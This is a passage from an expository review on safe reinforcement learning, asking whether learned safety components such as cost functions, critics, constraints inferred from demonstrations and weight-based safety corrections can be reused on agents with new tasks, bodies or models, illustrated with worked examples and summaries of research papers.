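# Can safety knowledge be learned apart from a policy and reused on other agents?

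## Costs, critics and corrections, and what it means to reuse one

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do in the process. Researchers often train separate safety components, such as a network that predicts future harm, or a patch to a language model's weights that makes it refuse dangerous requests. These components take data and computing time to produce, and researchers develop each one with a particular agent. Whether a component still works with a different agent is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the component.

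The question matters in practice because developers keep retraining the models behind their agents. They fine-tune a language model (train it further on narrower data) for one job, then do it again when new data arrives. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, and the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response rose by 7.70 percentage points on average. Repairing each new version takes computation and labelled data. Building safety in from the start of training takes far more, and in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers could do this once, on a small model, and transfer the result to other models.

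### The constrained decision problem

At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, usually a trained network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, uses a thermostat as an example. Turning the heater on below 70°F is a policy. How fast the room then warms is part of the dynamics, which the policy cannot change. A robot's dynamics include its own body, since worn tires or a heavier arm change the effect of the same command.

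Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. The designer supplies a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

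The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes near events count more than distant ones. Instead of using a constraint, which keeps harm separate from reward, a designer could subtract harm from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that penalties may encourage safe behavior but rarely guarantee it, because enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a constraint hard when its budget equals the lowest cost any run can have, which is commonly zero. A soft constraint allows an occasional run to exceed the budget as long as the average cost stays within it.

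### Cost against critic

The cost function $c(s,a)$ scores a single state and action. It might be 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. A critic estimates the total cost still to come. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity it estimates as

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

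where $\tau$ is a course of events that starts with state $s$ and action $a$ and continues under $\pi$. The policy appears in $Q_c^\pi$ and nowhere in $c$. Swap the policy and every later action in the sum can change, and the total with it, while the cost of any one action in any one state stays where it was.

A small example shows how much this can matter. A robot stands beside a ledge. On every step it spends there, it falls with probability 0.02. If it has not fallen, it either walks away for good or stays for another step. Policy A walks away with probability 0.9, policy B with probability 0.1. A fall costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and there is no discounting, so the expected total cost is just the probability $q$ of ever falling. Under A the robot falls at once with probability 0.02, or else survives (0.98), stays (0.1) and is back where it started:

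$$q_A = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 \times q_A \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; q_A = \frac{0.02}{0.902} \approx 2.2\%$$

$$q_B = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.9 \times q_B \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; q_B = \frac{0.02}{0.118} \approx 16.9\%$$

Under a 5% limit, A passes and B fails. An engineer who trains a critic on A and then uses it to check B will get 2.2% and approve a robot that falls about one time in six. The critic was trained correctly and its figure is exact for A, but that figure has little to do with B.

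The whole gap comes from how long each one spends at the ledge. A stays there for about 1.1 steps on average and B for about 8.5, and multiplying either number by 0.02 gives the corresponding fall probability. The same calculation works in general. Kushwaha and colleagues write the total cost as a sum over all state-action pairs, where each term is the pair's cost multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The policy and dynamics determine how often each pair is visited, and the cost function determines the cost per visit.

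The safest possible policy always leaves at the first chance and falls with probability 2.0%. That minimum depends on the ground, not on any particular policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method built on a related quantity. The method works out, independently of the policy in training, whether the remaining cost budget is enough to finish safely from a given state. At the ledge, a budget of 5% is enough, but a budget of 1% is not. A low minimum only means that a safe way on exists, and B still fails the 5% limit because it does not take that way.

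These errors do more damage in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Wu and colleagues explain that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate must be accurate enough to compare with a fixed threshold. A common training method gives cost a weight $\lambda$, raising it when the estimated total cost exceeds $d$ and lowering it when the total is below. An estimate on the wrong side of $d$ therefore moves $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. If A's critic were used to train B, the weight on falling would decrease while the robot was exceeding its limit more than threefold.

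### Failure and unavoidable failure

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The unavoidable-failure set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube, also contains the states from which nobody can prevent the harm, such as a car heading at full speed toward a tree one meter away. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as safe if some policy, starting there, keeps the system out of the failure set forever, regardless of disturbances such as wind or friction. Every other state belongs to the unavoidable-failure set.

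Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, express the same idea as a value function:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \; l(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

where $l$ is a margin that is negative inside the failure set. If even the best policy ends up with a negative margin at some point, then $V(s) < 0$ and the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts". Because the formula takes the maximum over all policies, no single policy survives in it. The dynamics do, since they decide which states follow.

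Qadri and colleagues show the effect with two simulated cars and one round obstacle. The agile car can adjust its speed and its turning rate by up to 1.5 units either way, while the sluggish car can adjust them by only 0.7. Both cars have the same failure set because the obstacle is the same, but the sluggish car has a larger unavoidable-failure set because it has to start turning earlier. The two sets would be identical for a car that could stop or turn instantly.

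This definition assumes the worst about disturbances. A slip is always possible on the strip beside the ledge, so the definition would count the entire strip as unavoidable failure. The 2.0% floor is a finer measure of unavoidable failure. Suppose now that the ground freezes and the chance of falling rises to 0.06 per step.

| | Firm ground | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fall | 1 | 1 |
| Fall probability, safest possible policy | 2.0% | 6.0% |
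| Fall probability, policy A | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Fall probability, policy B | 16.9% | 39.0% |

On ice no policy at all meets the 5% limit. Only the top row is the same in both columns.

### Reward models and safety corrections

Language models fit this scheme with some changes. In the standard training setup the state is a prompt and the action is the whole response. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, there are usually no dynamics to speak of, since the response does not determine the next prompt. (They come back when a model runs commands or holds a long conversation.) A reward model takes the place of the reward function. It is a network that scores responses, and developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

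$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only differences count. Scores of 3 and 1 imply that people prefer the first response 88% of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. A raw score therefore has no natural zero, and nobody can hold it against a budget $d$ without calibrating it first.

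A reward model is more like a cost function than a critic, because its formula contains no policy. The textbook contrasts reward models with value functions, the language-model counterpart of critics, whose training targets are typically computed from the current policy's outputs and so change whenever the policy does.

A safety correction changes an existing agent's outputs, weights or activations (the numbers passing through its network) to make it behave more safely, and does not score anything. In *SafeGene*, for example, Wang and colleagues train an adapter to make a deliberately degraded copy of a safe model behave like the original. They then add the resulting weight changes to other models, with one adjustable strength per layer. The changes fit only networks of a compatible shape, and Wang and colleagues claim reuse only within one model family.

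### Distribution shift

The formula for $c(s,a)$ contains no policy, but a *learned* cost function is trained on states and actions that some policy produced. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a component was trained on and those in which it is now used. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) defines this precisely for logged data as the difference between the state-action pairs in the log and those that the policy being evaluated would produce.

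A is still at the ledge on the third step in about 1% of visits, and B in about 78%. This difference does no harm in the example, since the third step is exactly like the first. But if the edge crumbled under a robot that lingered, a log of A's behavior would contain almost no data on this, and a cost function or critic fitted to the log would have to extrapolate. A reused critic can therefore be wrong for B both because it predicts the future under A's policy and because its training data may cover too little of where B goes. Only the second problem affects a reused cost function.

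Training a policy against a learned critic worsens the effect of the critic's errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the policy drifts toward unfamiliar actions whose value the critic happens to overrate. When the critic estimates costs, the policy drifts toward actions whose harm the critic underrates. Wu and colleagues measured this in a standard algorithm that learns from stored data. Its cost estimates were well below the true costs, and its policies broke their limits.

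### Three kinds of reuse

"Giving a component to another agent" can mean different things. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, to show that the old and new settings can differ in any part of the problem: the positions open to the robot, the torque range of its joints, the reward, the physics, the starting posture or the length of a run. For safety components, it helps to separate three cases, each involving a source agent, with which the component was learned, and a new agent, which receives it.

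In the mildest case, the same agent gets a new task, so the reward changes but the body, physics and harms stay the same. A correct cost function and the unavoidable-failure set carry over, but the critic does not, because a new task means a new policy. For example, a robot told to inspect the ledge instead of passing it will start to behave like B. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) lists this as a separate class of transfer and gives its method as successor features, which predict how often a policy will encounter each of a list of measured features.

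Safety knowledge is harder to reuse on an agent with a new body or new dynamics, because the set of states from which failure is unavoidable also changes. Cao and Bansal trained a model of a simulated car's motion on ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. Existing safety filters, which replace a policy's dangerous actions, relied on that model, so they reacted too little and the car hit an obstacle. If the new body also has different actions, even $c(s,a)$ must be restated for those actions before use.

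The last case is a new trained model, which may be a fine-tuned copy, a successor or a network from another company. Shang and colleagues work at the far end of this range, using a safety-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters to teach larger models from a different family. The physics may not have changed in this case. Reusing an evaluator depends on whether the new model's outputs resemble those the evaluator learned from. Reusing a correction to weights or activations also depends on whether the two networks are similar enough internally.

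Researchers have given three answers to whether safety knowledge learned from one agent can be reused on others. The first is that harm is a fact about the environment, so developers can learn a constraint once and apply it to any agent that acts there. The second is that a learned evaluator is reliable only for policies similar to those that produced its data, so each new agent needs fresh data or at least a fresh check. The third is to store the part that depends on the policy, namely which outcomes it will lead to and how often, separately from the costs, and to recombine the two when either changes.

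## The case that harm belongs to the environment: constraints learned from one agent and given to others

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that constraints are often part of the environment, so developers can learn them with one agent and give them to others. Their example is a speed limit, which applies to every vehicle, whatever its engine or destination. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about tasks in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, where the example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

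Kim and colleagues propose learning such rules from recordings of safe behavior instead of having an engineer write them down. They argue that many of the rules are hard to put into a formula, and that people forget to state what any human helper would take for granted.

### Learning a constraint from safe demonstrations

The method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, needs a known reward and a set of demonstrations by an expert who pursues that reward safely. Anwar and colleagues illustrate it with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter route. The expert takes the longer one. An agent that trains in a simulator without the lion will choose the short route, which earns more reward. The expert's detour is the evidence that something is wrong there, because the expert gave up reward to make it. The algorithm searches for such sacrifices in a loop:

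1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint, which at the start forbids nothing.
2. Compare the states and actions of this policy with those in the demonstrations.
3. Raise the cost of whatever the policy does and the expert avoids.
4. Train again under the new constraint, and repeat until the policy no longer earns extra reward through behavior the expert avoids.

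Anwar and colleagues represent the constraint as a network whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. They train it with an added term that pulls the outputs toward 1, so that it forbids no more than is needed to explain the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues state the problem as an optimization. Let $J(\pi, f)$ be the expected total of a function $f$ over a run of policy $\pi$, let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy, and let $\mathcal{F}_c$ be the set of candidate constraints. They look for

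$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le J(\pi_E, c) \;\; \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{F}_c .$$

In words, the policy should earn as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert under every candidate constraint. With $K$ tasks in the same environment, each task $k$ has its own reward $r^k$, expert $\pi_E^k$ and cost weight $\lambda^k$, and all of them share one constraint $c$:

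$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}_c} \; \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}} \; \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K} > 0} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ J(\pi_E^k,\, r^k - \lambda^k c) - J(\pi^k,\, r^k - \lambda^k c) \Big].$$

This is a game in the mathematical sense. The policies are trained to beat the experts at reward minus weighted cost, while $c$ is chosen to make the experts score higher. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task and with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found during the game yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks toward zero. This guarantee covers only the task the constraint was learned from. Reuse on a new task is harder, and a single task is a poor basis for it.

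### Why one task forbids too much

An expert doing one job visits only a small part of the environment. Policies in training usually receive a bonus for randomness, so they visit nearly all of it. The surest way to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's is then to forbid every state the expert did not visit. A constraint learned from a robot making toast could therefore put the sink off limits, which would not interfere with making toast but would prevent a robot from washing dishes.

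Demonstrations of several tasks partly solve this problem, because a state is still treated as possibly unsafe only if no expert entered it on any task. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a constraint cost of 1 per step. Experts demonstrated ten tasks, each with a different goal. A constraint learned from one task contained nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints, or taking their maximum, also failed. A single constraint learned jointly from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the maze, and the policies trained under it matched the experts in both reward and violations.

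The demonstrations came from those same ten tasks, so the support for an eleventh is theoretical. Kim and colleagues show that recovering the true constraint exactly can take as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, each of them restricted by the constraint. For a 7-by-7 grid with five actions, that can mean 245 experts. They also prove a weaker guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A number of tasks that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints is enough to make new tasks safe on average. Both results assume that the dynamics never change.

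### Giving the constraint to another body

Anwar and colleagues did change the body. They first trained the constraint on Ant, whose state has 113 numbers and whose actions have eight. Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and the true constraint forbade every position with $x < -3$. They then froze the learned constraint and trained two new agents under it from scratch. One was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for circling counterclockwise at a distance of 10 from the origin, so the forbidden zone cuts off a large part of its circle. The other was an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. (Freezing a learned function and training a new agent on it is also the design of the relearning tests that researchers apply to reward functions.)

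Across five runs, both new agents reached the level of an expert. Two simpler methods failed the same test. One trained a classifier once to tell expert behavior from unconstrained behavior. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation method, to learn a constraint on top of the known reward. Both constraints kept the new agents out of the forbidden zone, but they forbade so much that the agents could not complete their tasks. These agents earned less reward than one that ignored the constraint and had its runs cut short at the first violation.

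On the original Ant, the GAIL variant did as well as the method of Anwar and colleagues. A developer who tested both only on that agent would have had no reason to prefer either, and would have discovered the difference after the transfer.

The methods above require a known reward, but the method in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) does not. It infers one overall reward from the demonstrations and splits it into a task part and a remainder, $r = r_p + r_c$. The task part may use only features the designer has marked as relevant to the task, such as the distance to the goal. Within that limit, the algorithm picks the $r_p$ whose policy behaves most like the policy for the overall reward. The remainder, $r_c$, becomes the constraint for new tasks.

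In their main test, Jang and colleagues had a simulated tray carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Their method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was tested in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object, two of them new. Its success rate reached 89.1%, and it beat the method of Anwar and colleagues by up to 72% on the new objects. The older method had done reasonably well when the start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations. Jang and colleagues explain its decline by showing that its constraints correlated strongly with the true task reward, so the constraints had also captured part of the old task. They also ran their method on a real robot arm, which learned from a bar and then carried a T-shaped object.

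*ILCL* (2025) applies the same kind of transfer test to rules about the order of events, such as "wash the knife before cutting the bread". A cost on a single state and action cannot express such a rule unless the state also records the past. The ledge, the plate and the speed limit do not need that record, but many safety procedures would.

### What the demonstrations reveal

The main objection to this program comes from Qadri and colleagues, who prove that a constraint learned this way is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This set depends on the dynamics of the agent that gave the demonstrations.

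Two cars driving toward an obstacle on a straight road illustrate the problem. Car A can brake at 8 m/s², car B at only 4 m/s². The stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, so at 20 m/s car A needs 25 meters and car B needs 50. Recordings of a careful driver in car B will never show the car doing 20 m/s at 40 meters from the obstacle, even though the car has not yet crashed in that state. An algorithm that learns only from the recordings cannot tell whether the driver avoids a state because it is itself a crash or because it would lead to one.

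Lemma 4.1 in the paper makes this exact. It states that two experts with the same objective face problems with identical solutions if one must never enter the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ and the other must never enter the unavoidable-failure set. A policy that stays out of $\mathcal{F}$ forever cannot pass through the unavoidable-failure set, since from there it would end up in $\mathcal{F}$. A policy that stays out of the unavoidable-failure set also stays out of $\mathcal{F}$, because the unavoidable-failure set contains $\mathcal{F}$. Both problems therefore permit the same policies and have the same best ones, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which of the two sets the expert was avoiding.

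This leaves open which of the two sets the algorithm will return. Theorem 4.2 settles that for an idealized version with a perfect solver, and a single round of the loop is enough. In that round there is no constraint yet, and the bonus for randomness makes the learner visit every state with some positive frequency $\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)$. The best possible classifier between learner states and expert states then assigns the cost

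$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

The cost is infinite in the unavoidable-failure set, because the expert never visits those states, and finite everywhere else, because the expert acts a little randomly and sometimes visits every other state. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the unavoidable-failure set. This result depends on the demanding assumption that the expert sometimes visits every safe state. With many tasks, the experts only need to cover the safe states between them.

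Qadri and colleagues checked the result with the agile and sluggish cars described earlier, using the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues. Each car supplied about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals around the obstacle. A numerical solver computed each car's true unavoidable-failure set on a grid of eight million combinations of position and heading. The learned constraints approximately matched these sets, and the sluggish car's constraint was visibly larger than the agile car's. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to thin coverage, since each additional task requires training another policy in every round.

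In the straight-road example, suppose a developer learns the constraint from car B and gives it to car A. Car A must then be below 20 m/s by the time it is 50 meters from the obstacle, although 25 meters would be enough. If its task starts at 20 m/s and 40 meters from the obstacle, the constraint permits no solution.

In the opposite direction, car B is given car A's constraint, which forbids 20 m/s only within 25 meters. At 20 m/s and 30 meters, car B satisfies the constraint but will violate it ten meters later however hard it brakes. A policy trained to respect the constraint over a whole run will learn to start braking at 50 meters, so using car A's constraint does it no harm. A filter that only checks whether the current state is forbidden would allow car B's state at 30 meters, and car B would crash.

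Qadri and colleagues analyze the general case theoretically, without a transfer experiment. A constraint learned from a perfectly agile system doesn't make a slower one unnecessarily cautious, because it contains only the failure set. A constraint from a slow system makes a more agile one too cautious. Transferring a constraint from a moderately agile system to a slow one can also limit performance unnecessarily, because the slow system must avoid states from which it would drift into the other's forbidden set, even where it could still have missed the obstacle.

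These errors all make the constraint too cautious. Any agent's unavoidable-failure set contains the failure set, so a new agent that stays out of the first agent's unavoidable-failure set for a whole run is safe, whatever its body. If the objection is right, we should therefore expect lost performance and unsolvable tasks more than accidents. But this holds only if the constraint is accurate and the agent always obeys it, and a learned constraint with gaps in its coverage guarantees neither.

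### Why the Ant transfer worked anyway

Even if a learned constraint depends on the source agent's dynamics, Ant's agility could explain why its constraint suited Point and a damaged Ant. Qadri and colleagues point out that much constraint-learning research uses agile systems, in which the failure set and the unavoidable-failure set nearly coincide. Ant is probably such a system here, since it walks, can stop within a short distance, and the rule was a straight line across the floor. An Ant with two dead legs is also less mobile than the original, so this transfer ran in the least harmful direction.

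Anwar and colleagues made the transfer to Point easier by retraining the constraint on the $x$ and $y$ position alone, because most of Ant's 113 state variables describe joints and legs that Point does not have. The two cars show how this restriction can help. At 1 m/s, car B stops within 13 centimeters, so if its recordings include slow approaches, they contain almost every position up to the obstacle. A constraint learned from both speed and distance will encode car B's brakes, but one learned from position alone will forbid only the obstacle and so recover the failure set.

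The other successful transfers also depended heavily on the choice of inputs. In two single-task experiments, Kim and colleagues recovered the true constraint, a speed limit in one and a boundary line in the other, after restricting it to a linear function of velocity or position. In one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to follow a wall at a fixed distance. The state they supplied already included the distance to the wall, so the rule had the same form for walls of any shape. In each case the experimenters knew roughly what the harm was and chose measurements that would express it for any agent. This is sensible, but it means part of the separation between harm and agent came from the designer and not from the demonstrations.

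Qadri and colleagues suggest choosing features that do not depend on the dynamics. They also suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. For cars A and B, those states are car A's set. This set comes closer to the obstacle than car B's does, but it still includes 20 m/s at 24 meters. Adding demonstrations from a more agile car would reduce this error.

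### A separate cost or a correction to the reward

Reuse also depends on whether an algorithm learns a cost and a weight $\lambda$ separately or learns their product directly, as a correction $\Delta r$ that it adds to the known reward. Learning the product removes one layer from the loop. Hugessen and colleagues proposed this shortcut in 2024 and found that it did not hurt constraint learning, which raised doubts about whether learning separate constraints is worthwhile.

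*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two and finds that the correction is easier to learn but the cost transfers better. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large for the separate cost, which is 100 times for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 10,000 times for 0.99. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

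Their example of a failed transfer has two paths. In the source environment, a path through an unsafe state earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, yet the expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.1 on the unsafe state explains this choice, because it lowers the unsafe path's total to 0.9. In the target environment, the unsafe path earns 2.1 and the safe path earns 0.9. With the same correction, the unsafe path totals 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so a new agent takes the unsafe path. A hard constraint forbidding the unsafe state would have kept the agent out of it for any pair of rewards.

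This is because the correction equals $-\lambda c$. The cost $c$ may well belong to the environment, but $\lambda$ is only large enough to outweigh the rewards for unsafe behavior in the source task. An agent that receives only $c$ sets its own $\lambda$ during training. A correction of −100 would have fitted the demonstrations equally well and still worked after the transfer, but the demonstrations give no basis for choosing −100 over −1.1.

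Yue and colleagues also tested both methods in four small grid worlds. The target worlds raised the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The corrections converged faster in the source worlds but led to unsafe policies in the target worlds, where the separate costs led to policies with no violations and expert-level reward. A fifteenfold increase is a severe test for a fixed penalty, but a developer who gives an agent a new task may well change its rewards by that much.

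The safety guarantee for separate costs holds only for hard constraints. With a soft constraint, a policy may visit a costly state and make up for it elsewhere, so new dynamics can undermine a learned cost too, although the cost still resists changes in reward better than a correction does. The guarantee also covers only actions that are both forbidden and tempting in the source environment as well as the target, because the algorithm infers a cost where the expert passed up reward. If the lion had been sitting on a bridge that led away from the goal, the expert would have had no reason to go near it, and the demonstrations would contain nothing to warn a new agent whose goal lay across that bridge.

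### Which demonstrations pin down a reward

Researchers have studied transfer to new dynamics in more mathematical depth for rewards than for constraints. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that constraint learning grew out of, infers a reward from expert behavior, and its results also depend on the dynamics of whoever gave the demonstrations. Pick any function $v$ of the state and add to the reward

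$$u(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') .$$

The discounted expected total of $u$ over a whole run is $v(s_0)$, the value at the starting state, for every policy. Adding $u$ therefore does not change how policies rank, and demonstrations cannot reveal whether it is present. But the formula contains $P$, so under different dynamics the terms no longer cancel and the addition begins to affect behavior.

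Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and safety constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. They also warn against ignoring the constraints and inferring one combined reward, for much the same reason as Yue and colleagues.

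Demonstrations from a second expert, with the same reward but different dynamics, can remove the ambiguity, because an addition to the reward that doesn't change behavior under one set of dynamics usually does under another. Earlier theory had a yes-or-no test for whether two sets of dynamics were different enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing this test is not sufficient when the data are finite. Its counterexample has two states, with a reward for being in state 1. Under both experts' dynamics, actions have almost no influence on the next state, so both experts act more or less at random. The true reward with its sign reversed explains this behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward heads for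 the wrong state.

They replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how differently two flat spaces are oriented. For each set of dynamics, the invisible additions form such a space. A navigator who fixes a ship's position from two bearings meets the same geometry. Each bearing puts the ship on a line, and the position is where the lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either bearing moves the crossing point a long way, and if they meet at a wide angle it hardly moves. The smallest principal angle is always zero, since a constant is invisible under any dynamics, so the second angle $\theta_2$ is the one that counts. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then an agent trained on it under *any* dynamics loses at most

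$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this bound about 90 times larger. The constants can be very unfavorable, so the formula is more useful for comparing pairs of demonstrators than for certifying a reward.

A reward learned from a single expert transfers to environments whose dynamics are close to the expert's, and the bound on lost reward grows with the largest angle between the two dynamics. Yue and colleagues prove a similar bound for learned costs. If the true constraint is the same in both environments and the dynamics are similar, the new agent loses little reward.

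Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour checked the two-expert result in a grid world where each expert faced wind from a different direction. They tested the learned rewards with wind from a third direction, and with no wind but rearranged controls. Stronger wind widened the angle between the experts, and the learned rewards transferred better. The remedy is to vary the demonstrator's dynamics widely, which Qadri and colleagues also propose for constraints, though they reach it differently.

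But demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the dynamics for each new demonstration by the expert. After an optional warm-up that cycles through all the available dynamics, the algorithm picks those that would give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. On a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way without the warm-up worked as well as 100 gathered by cycling. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze with every goal blocked, the expert wanders evenly, which reveals that none of the ordinary squares carries a reward.

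Villin and colleagues also tested the rewards learned after 100 demonstrations on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst-case loss, in hundredths of a unit of reward. "Evenly varied" means that every pair of training dynamics differed strongly, and "unevenly varied" means that some pairs were similar and others very different.

| Source of demonstrations | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
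|---|---|---|
| Dynamics chosen by the algorithm | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| All training dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed set of dynamics, reward learned | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One fixed set of dynamics, behavior copied | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows count against the idea that a reward is automatically more portable than a policy. When the demonstrations came from a single set of dynamics, copying the expert's behavior and using the copy unchanged worked better than learning a reward and training a new policy on it. Learning a reward worked better only when the demonstrations came from several sets of dynamics. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error remains, however many demonstrations the expert gives, if the new dynamics depend on a part of the reward that none of the training dynamics expose. Their experiments and guarantees cover small environments with finitely many states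 and rewards that are linear in known features, so we shouldn't expect the same savings on a robot with cameras.

### What the objection leaves standing

When the new agent has the same body as the source agent and only the task differs, the objection by Qadri and colleagues does not apply, because the source agent's unavoidable-failure set carries over. That set is even more useful than the failure set, because a new policy does not have to learn by trial and error which states make failure inevitable. Qadri and colleagues therefore expect training to need fewer samples. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies this idea, using the same two-part loop to build a control barrier function, a function of the state that safety filters use to keep a system out of danger. The remaining risks are that the constraint is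 too strict because it was learned from too few tasks, and that it misses harms the expert had no incentive to cause.

The claim that harm belongs to the environment needs qualifying when a constraint is transferred to an agent with a different body. The obstacle is the same for both cars, so harm does belong to the environment in the sense the claim's defenders intend. But safe demonstrations reflect both the harm and the demonstrator's ability to avoid it. Separating the two requires an agile demonstrator, demonstrators with very different dynamics, or a designer who already knows which measurements define the harm. A designer who can state the failure set directly does not need to infer it from demonstrations, because a solver can use it to compute, for each body, the states from which that body cannot avoid failure.

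## A critic or filter trained apart from the task policy

Developers who can recognize a failure when it happens can train a component solely to prevent it, then use that component with whatever policy does the task. If the component did not depend on that policy at all, they could replace the policy and keep using the same component.

### A critic that blocks risky actions

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained an early version, which they call a safety critic. The agent first practices where failures do little damage, such as in a simulator. An indicator $\mathcal{I}(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. From this experience, a network learns to estimate the discounted probability of failing:

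$$Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

The agent then moves to a harder task. At each step it samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold (0.1 by default). It uses the policy to choose among the rest. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

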